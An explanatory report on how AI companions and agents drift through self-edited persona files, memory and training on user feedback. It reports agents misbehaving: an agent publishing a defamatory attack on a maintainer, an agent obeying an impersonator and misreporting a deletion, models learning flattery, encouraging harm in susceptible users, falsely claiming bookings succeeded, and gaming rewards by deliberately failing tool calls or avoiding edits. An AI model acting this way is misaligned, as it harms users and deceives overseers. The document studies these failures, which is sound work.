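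In each pass, the file shapes the model's behaviour, the behaviour affects what goes into memory, and the memory is used to edit the file. Dana's reactions are real feedback, but by the second pass she is reacting to behaviour that the first edit produced. The model also selects which of her reactions to record.

It is unclear how often agents edit themselves like this without being asked. On its website, Bau Lab describes agents that install their own tools and fix faults at 3 a.m. on their own initiative. But *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, reports that people initiated most of the actions taken by agents from the same lab, and that the agents usually asked for detailed instructions even when their owners wanted them to act alone.

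### The MJ Rathbun case

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to the code of Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's maintainers, rejected it. The agent then researched him and published a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking him, which Shambaugh considers defamatory. It later published an apology. MJ Rathbun was a coding agent, not a companion, but it had the kind of persona file described above, which may have contributed to the attack.

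Longterm Wiki's *OpenClaw Matplotlib Incident (2026)* (2026) dates the incident to 10–12 February and the creation of the agent's GitHub account to 31 January. If the agent began running then, its file had about ten days to change before the attack.

The agent's operator later came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh published their explanation and the agent's SOUL.md in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator described the project as a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software. They ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything it did. They told it to find and fix bugs, submit the fixes, and schedule its own reminders for almost everything.

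The operator had also told the agent to blog often about its work, so they could follow it there instead of receiving messages. The set-up therefore let the agent publish without review. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually told it to respond without asking. They say they did not order the attack on Shambaugh or read it before it appeared. When the agent reported the angry reaction, they told it only to "act more professional". The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's conditional apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." The operator did not explain why they left the agent running for six days after the post.

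The persona file began by describing the agent as important and "a scientific programming God". Its instructions were to have strong opinions, push back against people or AIs who tried to intimidate it, and champion free speech. The text under the heading "The Only Real Rule" was "Don't be an asshole. Don't leak private shit. Everything else is fair game." Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was. It was a plain description of a character, with none of the elaborate tricks that people use to get around a model's safety training.

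The attack broke the only rule in the file. If the operator's account is true, nobody chose the attack. Whether someone should have foreseen it depends partly on who made the character so combative.

### Who wrote the file?

The operator could not say when two of the lines, "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", were added to the file or changed. They said the agent had spent time early on at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and absorbed material from it.

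Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote and published the post without instruction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a person wrote it while pretending to be an AI. As evidence that the agent acted alone, he cited the speed of the research and writing, and a continuous 59-hour run of activity that included the code proposal, the attack and the apology. The agent's posts also had many marks of machine-written text, while the operator's own post had spelling mistakes and a different voice. But nobody could verify the anonymous operator's story, no logs were available beyond the public activity on GitHub, and the operator could have sent messages at any time during those 59 hours.

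Shambaugh's 75% covers two versions of events, and he did not split it between them. In the first, the operator wrote the file more or less as published, and the attack was a predictable result of negligence. In the second, the agent edited the file repeatedly, and its values drifted towards conflict. He thought the operator had probably written some of the lines and the agent had added others.

The evidence about authorship is mixed. The mistake in "Your a scientific programming God!" and the misspelling of "amendment" in the free-speech line suggest a human writer, although the operator could not trace the free-speech line. The file also told the agent to report any edits, so an operator who received no report might conclude that the agent had made none. But this operator paid little attention and had reason to play down their own part. The case for self-editing is that the default text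 invited it, the operator gave little guidance, and many of the other lines read like AI writing.

Some of those lines may instead have come from OpenClaw's personality guide. About six, including the rules on brevity, swearing and "charm over cruelty", closely match its ready-made prompt. The operator may have pasted the prompt in and left the agent to carry out the rewrite. If so, the machine-like style of these lines is poor evidence of gradual drift. The guide contained the prompt in July 2026, but it is not clear whether it did in February. The two lines that the operator could not trace do not appear in the prompt.

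MJ Rathbun's file also lacked a safeguard requiring the agent to check before taking certain actions in the outside world. OpenClaw has published at least two wordings of the default text, and both include it. Either the operator or the agent could have removed the safeguard, and its absence may have mattered as much as the aggressive lines.

The agent could not settle the question either. In a later post it wrote of its persona file, "I wrote this. Or maybe it was written for me." A model cannot remember making an edit unless a record of it is stored. Dated copies of the file would have shown when each line was added, though they might not have shown who suggested it. The case shows that an agent with an editable, fairly tame persona file can do serious harm, but without such copies it does not confirm that the agent rewrote itself into a hostile character.

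### Edits that other people cause

Shapira and colleagues had better records. In February 2026, they gave six OpenClaw agents persistent files, email accounts and Discord access, and invited twenty AI researchers to try to break them over two weeks. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had far more freedom than OpenClaw's defaults allow, and the researchers let several people use the same agent, which OpenClaw advises against. The researchers were looking for weaknesses, not measuring how often they occur.

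One researcher took over the persona file of an agent, Ash, by changing his Discord display name to that of Ash's owner. In a channel where they had already spoken, Ash noticed that his user ID didn't match. That suspicion didn't carry over to a new private channel, where Ash accepted him as its owner. He then got it to wipe its persistent files, including its character description and memory, and gave it a new name and a new administrator.

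Another researcher changed Ash's behaviour without editing its files each time. He persuaded it to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and to save a link to the document in its memory. He could still edit the document, and he added "holidays" on which the agent had to behave in particular ways. These edits would not have shown up in a check of Ash's own files, where the link stayed the same. Ash at first refused about half the time, but complied every time after he reworded the instructions. It tried to get other agents to shut down, removed people from the server who were named on a planted list of banned users, and shared the link with another agent unprompted.

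Attempts to delete information also showed that an agent's state can exist in more than one place. After Ash published researchers' names without their consent, one researcher demanded that it erase him from its memory. Ash removed the names from MEMORY.md and told him the record was gone. The system tracked changes to the file, so Ash could show which lines it had removed. But the names were still in the current conversation, and Ash soon contradicted itself by acknowledging that it knew him.

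In another case, an agent announced a change in its behaviour but apparently never stored it. After Mira, an agent running on Claude, moved a file for a researcher, another agent, Doug, warned that the request looked like an attempt to probe their systems. Mira agreed and said it would refuse such requests from the researcher in future. Shapira and colleagues found no entry for this policy in Mira's memory files, so it might not have survived into a new session. A companion that promised Dana it would stop criticising her sister could break the promise for the same reason.

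### Why restoring the file may not restore the behaviour

Tallam (2026) argues in *Layered Mutability* that restoring a companion's old persona file after a bad edit may come too late. Tallam divides an agent into five layers that can change: the original training on large amounts of text, the later training that shapes its conduct, its description of itself, its memory, and any changes to its weights after release. The self-description is the persona file, and a person can read it, compare versions and restore an old one. Memory is harder to judge, because a reviewer can read an entry without knowing how strongly it will influence a reply.

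Tallam gives each layer a score for how hard it is to govern:

g = μ × c × (1 − r) / (o + ε)

Here μ is how fast the layer changes, c is how strongly it affects later behaviour, r is how easily someone can reverse a change, and o is how easily people can observe it. All four range from 0 to 1, and ε is 0.05, which prevents division by zero. Tallam chose values to illustrate the idea and did not measure them. With these values, the persona file scores 1.00 × 0.50 × 0.05 / 1.05, or about 0.02. Memory scores 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.65 / 0.60, or about 0.61, and weight changes score 0.90. The example shows why a persona file that changes constantly might still be easier to control than memory that changes more slowly.

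The layers also affect each other. While an edited persona file is in use, the agent behaves differently and so collects different memories. Restoring the original file does not remove those memories. Tallam calls this the ratchet problem, and it gets worse the longer the edited file stays in use.

Tallam tested it with GPT-4.1 mini. The original persona file described an agent that reasoned carefully and acknowledged uncertainty, while the edited file described a concise, decisive agent that gave few caveats. In the memory phase, the agent repeatedly met users who preferred speed and confidence, and decided which interactions to store. It then answered five ambiguous questions about business and security decisions, such as whether to release a software fix with incomplete information. A larger model, GPT-4.1, scored how decisive the answers were in style and how well they fitted the persona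 file then in use.

| Condition | Persona file | Stored memories | Decisive style | Fit with current file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Careful | None | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edit only | Decisive | None | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edit plus memory | Decisive | Yes | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Reverted | Careful | Yes | 5.4 | 3.6 |

After the careful file returned, the agent remained much more decisive than the control. The share of the shift that survived is

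(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

About two-thirds of the change remained because the agent kept its memories. The agent also no longer matched its persona file, as the drop from 7.0 to 3.6 shows. A user who inspected only the file would have thought the old character was back.

This evidence is preliminary because it comes from a single author, one model family and five tasks, with another model as judge. The 0.68 may also combine the after-effects of the edit with ordinary attention to users' preferences. The memories came from users who wanted quick, confident answers, and an agent with a careful persona might reasonably try to provide them. Tallam did not test an agent that met the same users while the careful file was in use.

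Tallam also ran a pilot on ten tasks with GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. It used no judge and instead measured how far each answer was from the control answer to the same task. On a measure of meaning, GPT-4o mini's answers after restoration were on average 78% as far from the control as its answers with the edited file and memory. For Claude, the figure was 80%. These percentages can't be compared with the 0.68, which came from scores for one trait.

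They are also less impressive than they look. The memories in the pilot were 50 short technical questions and answers, unrelated to the tasks and not produced by the agent. Adding them to the context could have changed the answers even if nobody had edited the persona. Tallam acknowledges that the pilot cannot separate the two explanations, because no condition both restored the file and cleared the memory.

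Clearing everything would erase Dana's three years of shared history with the companion, and Dana might want to keep that history while getting the candid character back. Even letting only a human publish the persona file would not solve the problem, since a person's bad edit would leave memories behind in the same way.

### When the description changes but the conduct may not

The edits described so far mattered because they affected behaviour, but an agent can also rewrite its description of itself without acting any differently. Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *MICROVERSE*, built a simulation to record such rewrites. Twenty-five agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, lived on a grid where they needed water to survive and could trade, talk or attack. Their personas ranged from deeply helpful to ruthless. Each had a fixed profile of its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals,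 and a copy of that profile that it could revise.

The agents could revise the copy only when they reflected. Each agent scored the importance of its new memories from 1 to 10 and reflected when the total reached a set threshold. The model then received both profiles and some important memories, and either revised the copy or left it unchanged. The simulation also saved the profiles at regular intervals, regardless of when an agent revised its copy.

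Lower thresholds led to earlier and more frequent revisions. In a short run, five agents changed their profiles at a threshold of 40, two at 80 and one at 150. The first revisions came on average at time steps 18.6, 27 and 35, respectively. This is roughly what the design should produce, since a lower threshold gives an agent more chances to revise. It still matters to makers because they choose how often a companion reflects. If a companion also used importance scores, its character might change faster for users who had intense conversations.

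In a separate set of nine longer runs, agents added 111 moral boundaries to their profiles, and 27 of these concerned self-deception. One agent wrote, "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." The instructions for reflection did not mention self-deception, but they required the model to compare its old and new profiles and decide whether it had changed. That requirement, Claude's training and the story of survival in a desert may each encourage confession and talk of growth. Ng and colleagues had no control condition without personas, so they cannot tell these causes apart. They also sorted the boundaries into themes after seeing them, with no independent check.

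A raw count of edits can also overstate moral improvement. In one run, the ruthless agents gained a net nine boundaries, but after Ng and colleagues merged close paraphrases and sorted the rest, the net gain in boundaries that protected others was one. Most agents died before they could revise much, so the profiles with long histories came from unusual survivors.

The simulation did not enforce the boundaries, so an agent that had vowed not to attack could still attack. One agent, Hale, revised its profile five times without completing a trade, and eventually described itself as "capable of self-deception". Ng and colleagues treat such statements as changes in self-description, not as evidence of new values or self-knowledge. They have not yet tested whether a revision predicts what the agent does next. A companion could likewise add "I will always be honest with Dana" to its persona file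 and keep flattering her, and someone who read only the file might think it had become more honest.

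## What happens when a companion is trained on its users' reactions?

Training on users' reactions can change the companion for everybody, whereas editing a persona file changes it for one person. The company collects signs that people liked a reply, converts them into a score called the reward, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Staff decide what counts as liking a reply, but they don't write the behaviour that ends up earning high scores.

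### How a reaction becomes a reward

The clearest sign of a user's reaction is a rating, such as a thumbs-up or a heart, but few people give one. Han, Chen and colleagues report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) that users of Meta AI, Meta's general assistant, put a heart on about 0.1% of its messages. Companies therefore also look for signs in users' ordinary behaviour.

Chai Research runs an app on which people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company labelled replies using 50 million partial conversations. Under one scheme, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent at least a set number of messages after it. Under another, it counted as a failure if the user pressed the button to regenerate it. A third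 scheme used star ratings. The company's overall goal was to get users to return, which it measured by the share who came back on the thirtieth day. Because each such test took a month, it trained on the faster signals and used return visits to compare the results. Meta chose hearts partly for the same reason, because new users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week.

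The labels are used to train a reward model, a second model that estimates how likely a reply is to please:

R(reply) = P(engaging | reply, conversation so far)

The company can now score replies that nobody has rated, and it can use the scores in two ways. In selection, the chatbot drafts several replies and the app sends the one with the highest score, without changing the chatbot's weights. In reinforcement learning, the company repeatedly adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely.

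All of these signals can mislead. Dana might talk to her companion for two hours because it is helping her, or because it keeps reopening the quarrel with her sister. If it then suggests that she call her sister, she might end the conversation to do so. Under Chai's first scheme, the last reply in a conversation always counts as a failure, so the suggestion would get a zero.

### How a slight preference grows

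Suppose that thousands of users complain about their relatives, and the model answers either candidly or with flattery. Users approve of the candid reply 60% of the time and the flattering one 70% of the time. The model starts out giving each equally often. Each update multiplies the likelihood of each reply by e (about 2.718) raised to its approval rate, then rescales the two so that they add up to 1. After 30 updates, the ratio is

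flattering : candid = e^(30 × 0.7) : e^(30 × 0.6) = e³ : 1 ≈ 20 : 1

The model now flatters users about 95% of the time, although nobody asked for flattery and most people who received a candid reply liked it. The overall approval rate has risen only from 65% to about 69.5%, so a company tracking it would see a small improvement and might miss an almost complete change in the model's behaviour.

Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting behaviour. Training then looks for the behaviour that maximises

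average reward − λ × (distance from the starting behaviour)

where λ is the strength of the penalty and a standard measure called Kullback–Leibler divergence gives the distance. The best solution makes each reply's new likelihood proportional to its starting likelihood × e^(reward/λ). With λ = 0.1, the ratio of flattering to candid replies is e⁷ : e⁶, or about 2.7 to 1. Flattery settles at about 73%, and further updates do not raise it. With a weaker penalty of 0.02, it would reach 99%.

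Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this formula in general. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and sycophancy, in their definition, is agreement with a false belief that the user has expressed or implied. If p is the share of sycophantic replies before training, the change is

p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here m₁ is the average of e^(reward/λ) over the sycophantic replies, m₀ is the same average over the others, and Z is the average over all replies. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the model is equally likely to flatter or not. In the example, a model that flattered only 1% of the time would end up at 2.7%, so a persona that starts out firmly candid has some protection. But the protection wears off if the company retrains repeatedly and measures the distance from its latest release each time. Five such rounds would take the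 model from 1% to 60%.

The averages in the formula also give extra influence to the very highest scores. Suppose that candid replies always score 0.65, while nine in ten flattering replies score 0.6 and the tenth, which users adore, scores 1. Candid replies have the higher average, 0.65 against 0.64. With a strong penalty (λ = 1), slightly under half of the model's replies are flattering after training. With a weak penalty (λ = 0.1), 79% are, because training moves the model towards the few replies that users adored. A company could therefore check that candid replies score higher on average and still train a model that mostly flatters.

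Choosing among drafts has similar effects without any change to the weights. If the app drafts four replies and sends the one its reward model scores highest, and flattery always scores highest, then a chatbot that flatters in half its drafts will send a candid reply only one time in sixteen, when all four drafts are candid. A chatbot that flatters in only a tenth of its drafts would flatter in about a third of the replies it sends.

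All this assumes that people approve of flattery more often, and there is evidence that they do. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of human preference data that Anthropic had published. Agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred, and they sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. Feedback may not be the only cause of sycophancy. One earlier study found it in models before any training on feedback, although a later check did not find it in OpenAI's untuned models.

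Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia's analysis fits either finding, because it holds that training amplifies a bias already present in the reward. In their experiments, rewards often favoured agreement, and this caused drift in every set-up they tried. They propose reducing the reward for agreeing replies just enough to keep sycophancy from rising above its starting level. Their method works best when someone can tell which beliefs are false, and that is harder with a belief like Dana's sister being selfish.

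### Tay, BlenderBot 3 and Chai

The best-known early case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Its website promised that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", as quoted in International Business Times' *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Within a day Tay was posting offensive messages, and Microsoft's Peter Lee blamed a coordinated attack by a group of users. PCWorld noted that he didn't explain how the attack worked. Many people believed that users had typed "repeat after me" and that Tay parroted the phrases that followed and added them to its vocabulary. Tay is often cited as a warning about learning from the public, but without an explanation from Microsoft, it is unclear how much of its behaviour was learned and how much was repetition.

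Meta tried again in August 2022 with BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot on a public website for adults in the United States. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes it as an agent that "continually learns", but a footnote explains that the model is trained in large batches and "not updated online". Users could therefore teach bad habits only to a later version, after Meta's researchers had a chance to filter the data.

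Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, estimate that about 30% of participants held adversarial conversations or sent toxic messages. The researchers also paid people to check whether users' feedback was accurate. These judges rated as good 90% of the replies that users had liked, 82% of those with no reaction, and only 38% of those marked as off topic. But they saw nothing wrong with 46% of the replies that users had marked as inappropriate. The feedback was informative on the whole, though many individual complaints were unreliable.

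Xu and colleagues combined the paid judgements with the users' feedback, tried to screen out noisy and hostile input, and trained a new version, BlenderBot 3x. The share of good replies rose from 85.3% to 94.4%, and the new version also gave safer replies in difficult conversations. This is strong evidence for feedback training. A company's own testers cannot anticipate everything people will talk about, and users are quick to notice nonsensical or off-topic replies. They are much less likely to report flattery as a fault, so training on their feedback can reduce nonsensical and off-topic replies while making flattery worse.

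Chai's system instead looked for replies that kept people talking and brought them back, without trying to judge whether the replies were good. A chatbot that the company had trained on novels drafted four replies each time, and a reward model picked one. The best reward model lengthened conversations by up to 70%. In a separate 30-day test, each group of new users got a reward model with a different target. The results below compare each group with users who had no reward model.

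| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't regenerate the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Of the three targets, the one that lengthened conversations most was the worst at bringing people back. Avoiding replies that people rejected brought more of them back, so a company that wants loyal users need not maximise the time they spend chatting. The company itself reported these figures, in a paper that still has an "X" in place of some results. Irvine and colleagues also treat engagement as a sign that people are enjoying themselves, but their measures would count both a user who is having fun and one who would like to stop as successes.

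### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest public case of feedback training going wrong involves GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Many people grew attached to the model and were upset when OpenAI later replaced it. In late April 2025, an OpenAI update made it markedly more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

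OpenAI had already released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each, it trained the model on examples of ideal responses, then used reinforcement learning with several rewards, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the answer. Staff tested many small changes separately before combining them. The April update included changes to the use of feedback, memory and newer data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

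OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". A small change in the balance between rewards can be enough to change what the model learns. Suppose the main reward scores a candid answer 0.05 higher than a flattering one, while users' ratings score the flattering answer 0.1 higher. If the main reward counts for 80% of the total and ratings for the rest, the candid answer scores 0.02 higher overall. If the main reward counts for 60%, the flattering answer scores 0.01 higher, and training pushes the model towards flattery. These numbers are illustrative, since OpenAI did not publish its own. It also did not publish an experiment that removed only the ratings, so their exact contribution is unknown. Memory may have contributed too. OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that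 it did so broadly.

Several kinds of test failed to stop the release:

- **Automated tests** of behaviour generally looked good, but none of those that OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Its researchers were studying mirroring and emotional reliance, but that work had not yet become part of the release process.
- **Safety tests** focused mainly on direct harm by malicious users. A model that agrees too readily with an ordinary user could pass them.
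- **Expert testers** talked to the model at length. Some said that it "felt" slightly off, and some were more concerned about its changed tone, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy.
- **A trial with a small number of users** suggested that people liked the new version.

OpenAI followed the favourable numbers despite the testers' unease. The trial could not have been much of a check, because it relied on ratings, preferences and usage, and the update had already trained the model to earn good ratings. If users rewarded flattery in training, they would probably have rewarded it in the trial too.

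The release began on Thursday, 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff had concluded that the model was not behaving as they expected. Late that night, they changed its system prompt to reduce the problem, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had some 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of OpenAI's two posts about the episode. Neither post discusses whether memories stored over those days still affected the restored model.

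In the first post, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That may help with users who later regret a decision that flattery encouraged, but it would not help with users who remain happy to be flattered. In the second post, on 2 May, OpenAI promised that problems with personality, reliability or deception could now block a release even if the measurements looked good. It would also test for sycophancy before each release, give more weight to testers' impressions, sometimes let volunteers try a version early, and announce even subtle updates. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the effect to be small.

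This change counts as unintended under the policy test, because OpenAI's published Model Spec discourages sycophancy. Nobody seems to have chosen it either, since the company describes the effects as unintended. But it is harder to call the change unforeseen, because staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time.

### When only some users reward bad behaviour

The GPT-4o update affected users in general, which helped people notice it. A model could learn to behave badly only with the users who reward that behaviour. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*.

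The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had it talk to users played by other models, which rated its replies. They kept the conversations with especially good or bad ratings and trained the model on them using a method that needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They then repeated the process with new conversations from the updated model until the ratings stopped improving.

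At first, all the simulated users gave what the researchers call gameable feedback, which means that harmful behaviour could win their approval. In therapy-like conversations, users said they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal, and approved if the chatbot supported them. Within a few rounds, the chatbot began to encourage them. In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip with a tool that always failed, and users disliked hearing about errors. It learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to question whether the user should travel. When users were undecided about a harmful action, it learned to leave out the risks. When asked about politics, it agreed with even the most extreme views.

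Real users of a therapy-like chatbot would not all reward encouragement to take drugs. Williams and colleagues therefore made only a small share of users in that setting "gameable", meaning that they rewarded such encouragement, and had the rest reward sound advice. The gameable users' backgrounds suggested that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, while the other users' backgrounds suggested independence. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and still advised the other 98% properly. The result also held when the backgrounds did not describe the gameable users as gullible.

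This follows from how the reward works. A model that flattered everyone would lose approval from the 98%, and one that was candid with everyone would lose some from the 2%. A model gets the highest average approval by telling the two groups apart, if something in the context distinguishes them. An AI companion has plenty of such information, and the stored note about Dana's sister would be a very clear signal. Williams and colleagues warn that memory could allow users to train harmful behaviour that appears only with their own profile, perhaps without meaning to.

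The researchers tried two remedies. Mixing in ordinary safety training reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, even when it made up 75% of the data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often worked better, but in the booking setting it led the chatbot to stop lying about bookings and instead discourage people from making them, which the filter was less likely to catch.

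Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the change, because they use general questions and the model misbehaved only when the context suggested a susceptible user. In the version with 2% gameable users, the trained model scored the same as the original. Safety training improved some scores without reducing the harm in therapy-like conversations. When the researchers let a model write out its reasoning before replying, it usually justified harmful replies as good for the user. They do not treat this reasoning as proof of what caused the replies, because it can differ from the process that produces the answer.

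Similar behaviour appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The experiment's main limitation is that it had no real users. The researchers designed the feedback to reward harm, and they acknowledge that one of their settings, in which people who took the harmful action had a good experience, was unrealistic. Conversations lasted only one or two turns, and training on conversations of up to ten turns was too unstable to produce much more harm. The experiment shows that this kind of training can find a susceptible minority, but not how often that would happen in a product.

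There does not appear to be a direct replication from 2025 or 2026. The closest study with real users is from Meta, where Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three were rewarded for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (0.3), and the weight on predicted heart reactions was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users. The versions with heart weights of 0.1 and 0.3 received 9.7% and 28% more hearts, respectively, than the version with no reward for them.

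The most visible change was a more positive, "bubbly" tone. People often used a heart to end a conversation warmly, and when training put too much weight on hearts, a model began adding farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" This is reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to raise its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. The reward model also tended to give justified refusals lower scores, because users seldom give a heart to a chatbot that turns them down. Han and colleagues say in their summary that helpfulness and safety held up, but their detailed results show that both scores fell as predicted hearts rose. Helpfulness fell slightly in the version they preferred, which put less weight on hearts.

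This supports the general claim that a model trained on reactions will drift towards whatever prompts them, but it does not test whether the model treated susceptible people differently. The hearts clustered in a few kinds of use, including one the researchers call "AI bonding". People who use a general assistant for company may therefore have an outsized influence on how it talks to everyone.

### Does any product learn continuously from live use?

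At least one company comes close to training a model continuously on its users' reactions. Cursor makes software for programmers, including a coding model called Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues that was online by late March 2026, explains how the company updates the model's weights from live use. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, converts their responses into rewards and calculates new weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours. The weights are fixed between releases, but a release may last only a few hours.

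Cursor reports modest benefits from training Composer on live use. In a comparison involving users, the share of Composer's edits that remained in their code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Training on live use also avoids the need to simulate users, which is a weakness of experiments like Williams and colleagues'.

Composer also learned to cheat. Cursor originally discarded examples with incorrect tool calls, so Composer learned to make a broken call deliberately when it was likely to fail a task, to avoid a bad score. Later, it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose points for code it had not written. Staff monitoring the model noticed that it was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

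Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use, because real people who are trying to get something done will object, which in effect turns each hack into a bug report. This argument is reasonable for programming, where the code eventually has to work, but weaker for companionship. A companion that avoided every difficult subject would be acting much like Composer with its clarifying questions, since users can't dislike advice they never receive. But the companion's user might find this restful and so never complain.

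It is not known whether any companion maker updates weights this way. In 2023, Chai planned to retrain its chatbot and its reward model in turn on the latest conversations, but its paper describes this as future work. Replika's statements about using feedback do not settle the question, and neither does Nomi's silence about its in-house model. Cursor has shown that the engineering is feasible. A companion maker that matched Cursor's fastest schedule could replace its model more than 30 times a week, so by the time a user complained that her companion had changed, the maker might already have replaced that version.

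## Do systems that improve themselves keep their safety training?

Late in training, after a chat model has learned to write, developers teach it to refuse dangerous requests and to warn people about risks. Later changes can weaken these habits. When Cursor's Composer learned to avoid difficult work, staff noticed and changed the reward. A system that improves itself with less supervision might lose some of its caution before anyone noticed.

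Shao and colleagues tested this in the study that introduced the term misevolution, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They compared how safely AI systems behaved before and after using existing self-improvement methods, most of which were built to make systems better at programming or using computers. The study covers the four parts in their update rule: the model's weights, memory, tools and workflow.

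### When a model trains itself

In a method called Absolute Zero, a model writes its own coding problems and solves them. A program runs the code to check the answers, so people don't have to supply problems or solutions. Shao and colleagues compared four Qwen2.5 models before and after this training. One, a coding model with 7 billion parameters, improved from 54.0% to 72.6% on a mathematics test. But its share of safe replies to 400 harmful requests fell from 70.5% to 63.5%, and its refusal rate for malicious software requests fell from 31.3% to 0.6%. The other three models also gave fewer safe replies. In a separate run, with two models tested every ten training steps, safety declined gradually over 200 steps.

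The problems that the coding model had set itself contained nothing harmful, so the researchers looked for another cause. They trained a fresh copy of the starting model on the coding model's correct solutions, using them as ordinary training examples. The copy gave safe replies only 52.25% of the time, less often than the model that had trained itself. The researchers suspect that the pressure to do well at one kind of task overwrites safety training, as earlier research had found when developers fine-tuned models on harmless data. Their test compared only two training methods on one model, so the cause is still uncertain.

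Some of these models had little safety training to lose. Two were base models, which haven't been through the training stage that usually teaches refusal, and even the coding model had agreed to most of the requests for malicious software. SEAgent, an agent that operates a computer, gives better evidence because it could clearly refuse harmful instructions at the start. It trains on increasingly difficult tasks, which another component sets based on its recent failures. After training, it started work on a request to insert a horrific picture into an ordinary video to frighten viewers on social media. Across 140 risky tasks, the share it completed unsafely rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. The rise was steepest for phishing websites, from 18.2% to 71.4%, although each category had only about 14 cases.

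*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Adam Zweiger and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system that lets a model write its own training data. The model reads a passage and writes notes on what follows from it. The system then trains a small set of added weights on these notes and tests whether the model can answer questions about the passage without seeing it. It rewards notes that lead to better answers, so the model learns to write more useful ones. As the model trains on notes from more passages, it tends to forget earlier passages. The reward measures only correct answers, so it would not fall if the model became less cautious.

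### When an agent learns from its own record

A system can become less cautious without any change to its weights. SE-Agent, a coding agent, solves software problems and writes down the strategies that worked. Shao and colleagues ran it with a large model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, for three rounds on 50 real problems. They then gave the model the resulting notes and asked it to write malicious software. The model refused 54.4% of these requests with the notes, down from 99.4% without them. The share of successful attacks, in which it supplied what was requested, rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The remaining replies were neither refusals nor successful attacks, for instance because the code was incomplete.

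The result is surprising because the notes came from ordinary programming work. But the prompt containing them also told the model to learn from past successes, and the researchers report no comparison with irrelevant text of the same length. Ding and colleagues had found that even shuffled text from coding sessions changes a model's manner. Some of the fall in refusals may therefore come from having a lot of work-related text in the context, regardless of what the agent had learned.

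Another experiment is closer to companionship. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases, ten each in customer service, sales, medicine and finance. In each case, the model received six past interactions, three successful and three unsuccessful, and then a new request. In the service cases, success meant a satisfaction score of at least 90, and the model was also told how often each action had succeeded. When a customer asked what the exchange policy was, a model issued a refund because refunds had succeeded most often. In a medical case, the user had been shot, and Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing.

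The researchers call this deployment-time reward hacking, because the model repeats whatever earned good feedback before, even when it harms the user or the business. None of the seven models they tested did this without the memory. With it, unsafe responses in one run ranged from 14 out of 40 for GPT-5 to 39 out of 40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Human judges reached nearly the same totals as the AI judge.

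All seven models did better in finance than in customer service. Shao and colleagues think that an obvious crime or danger triggers a model's safety training, while a routine request does not. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 told a user with a gunshot wound to call an ambulance, even though such advice had earned poor ratings. It explained that safety had to come before satisfaction in a real emergency. But the same model failed six of the ten medical cases and all ten customer service cases.

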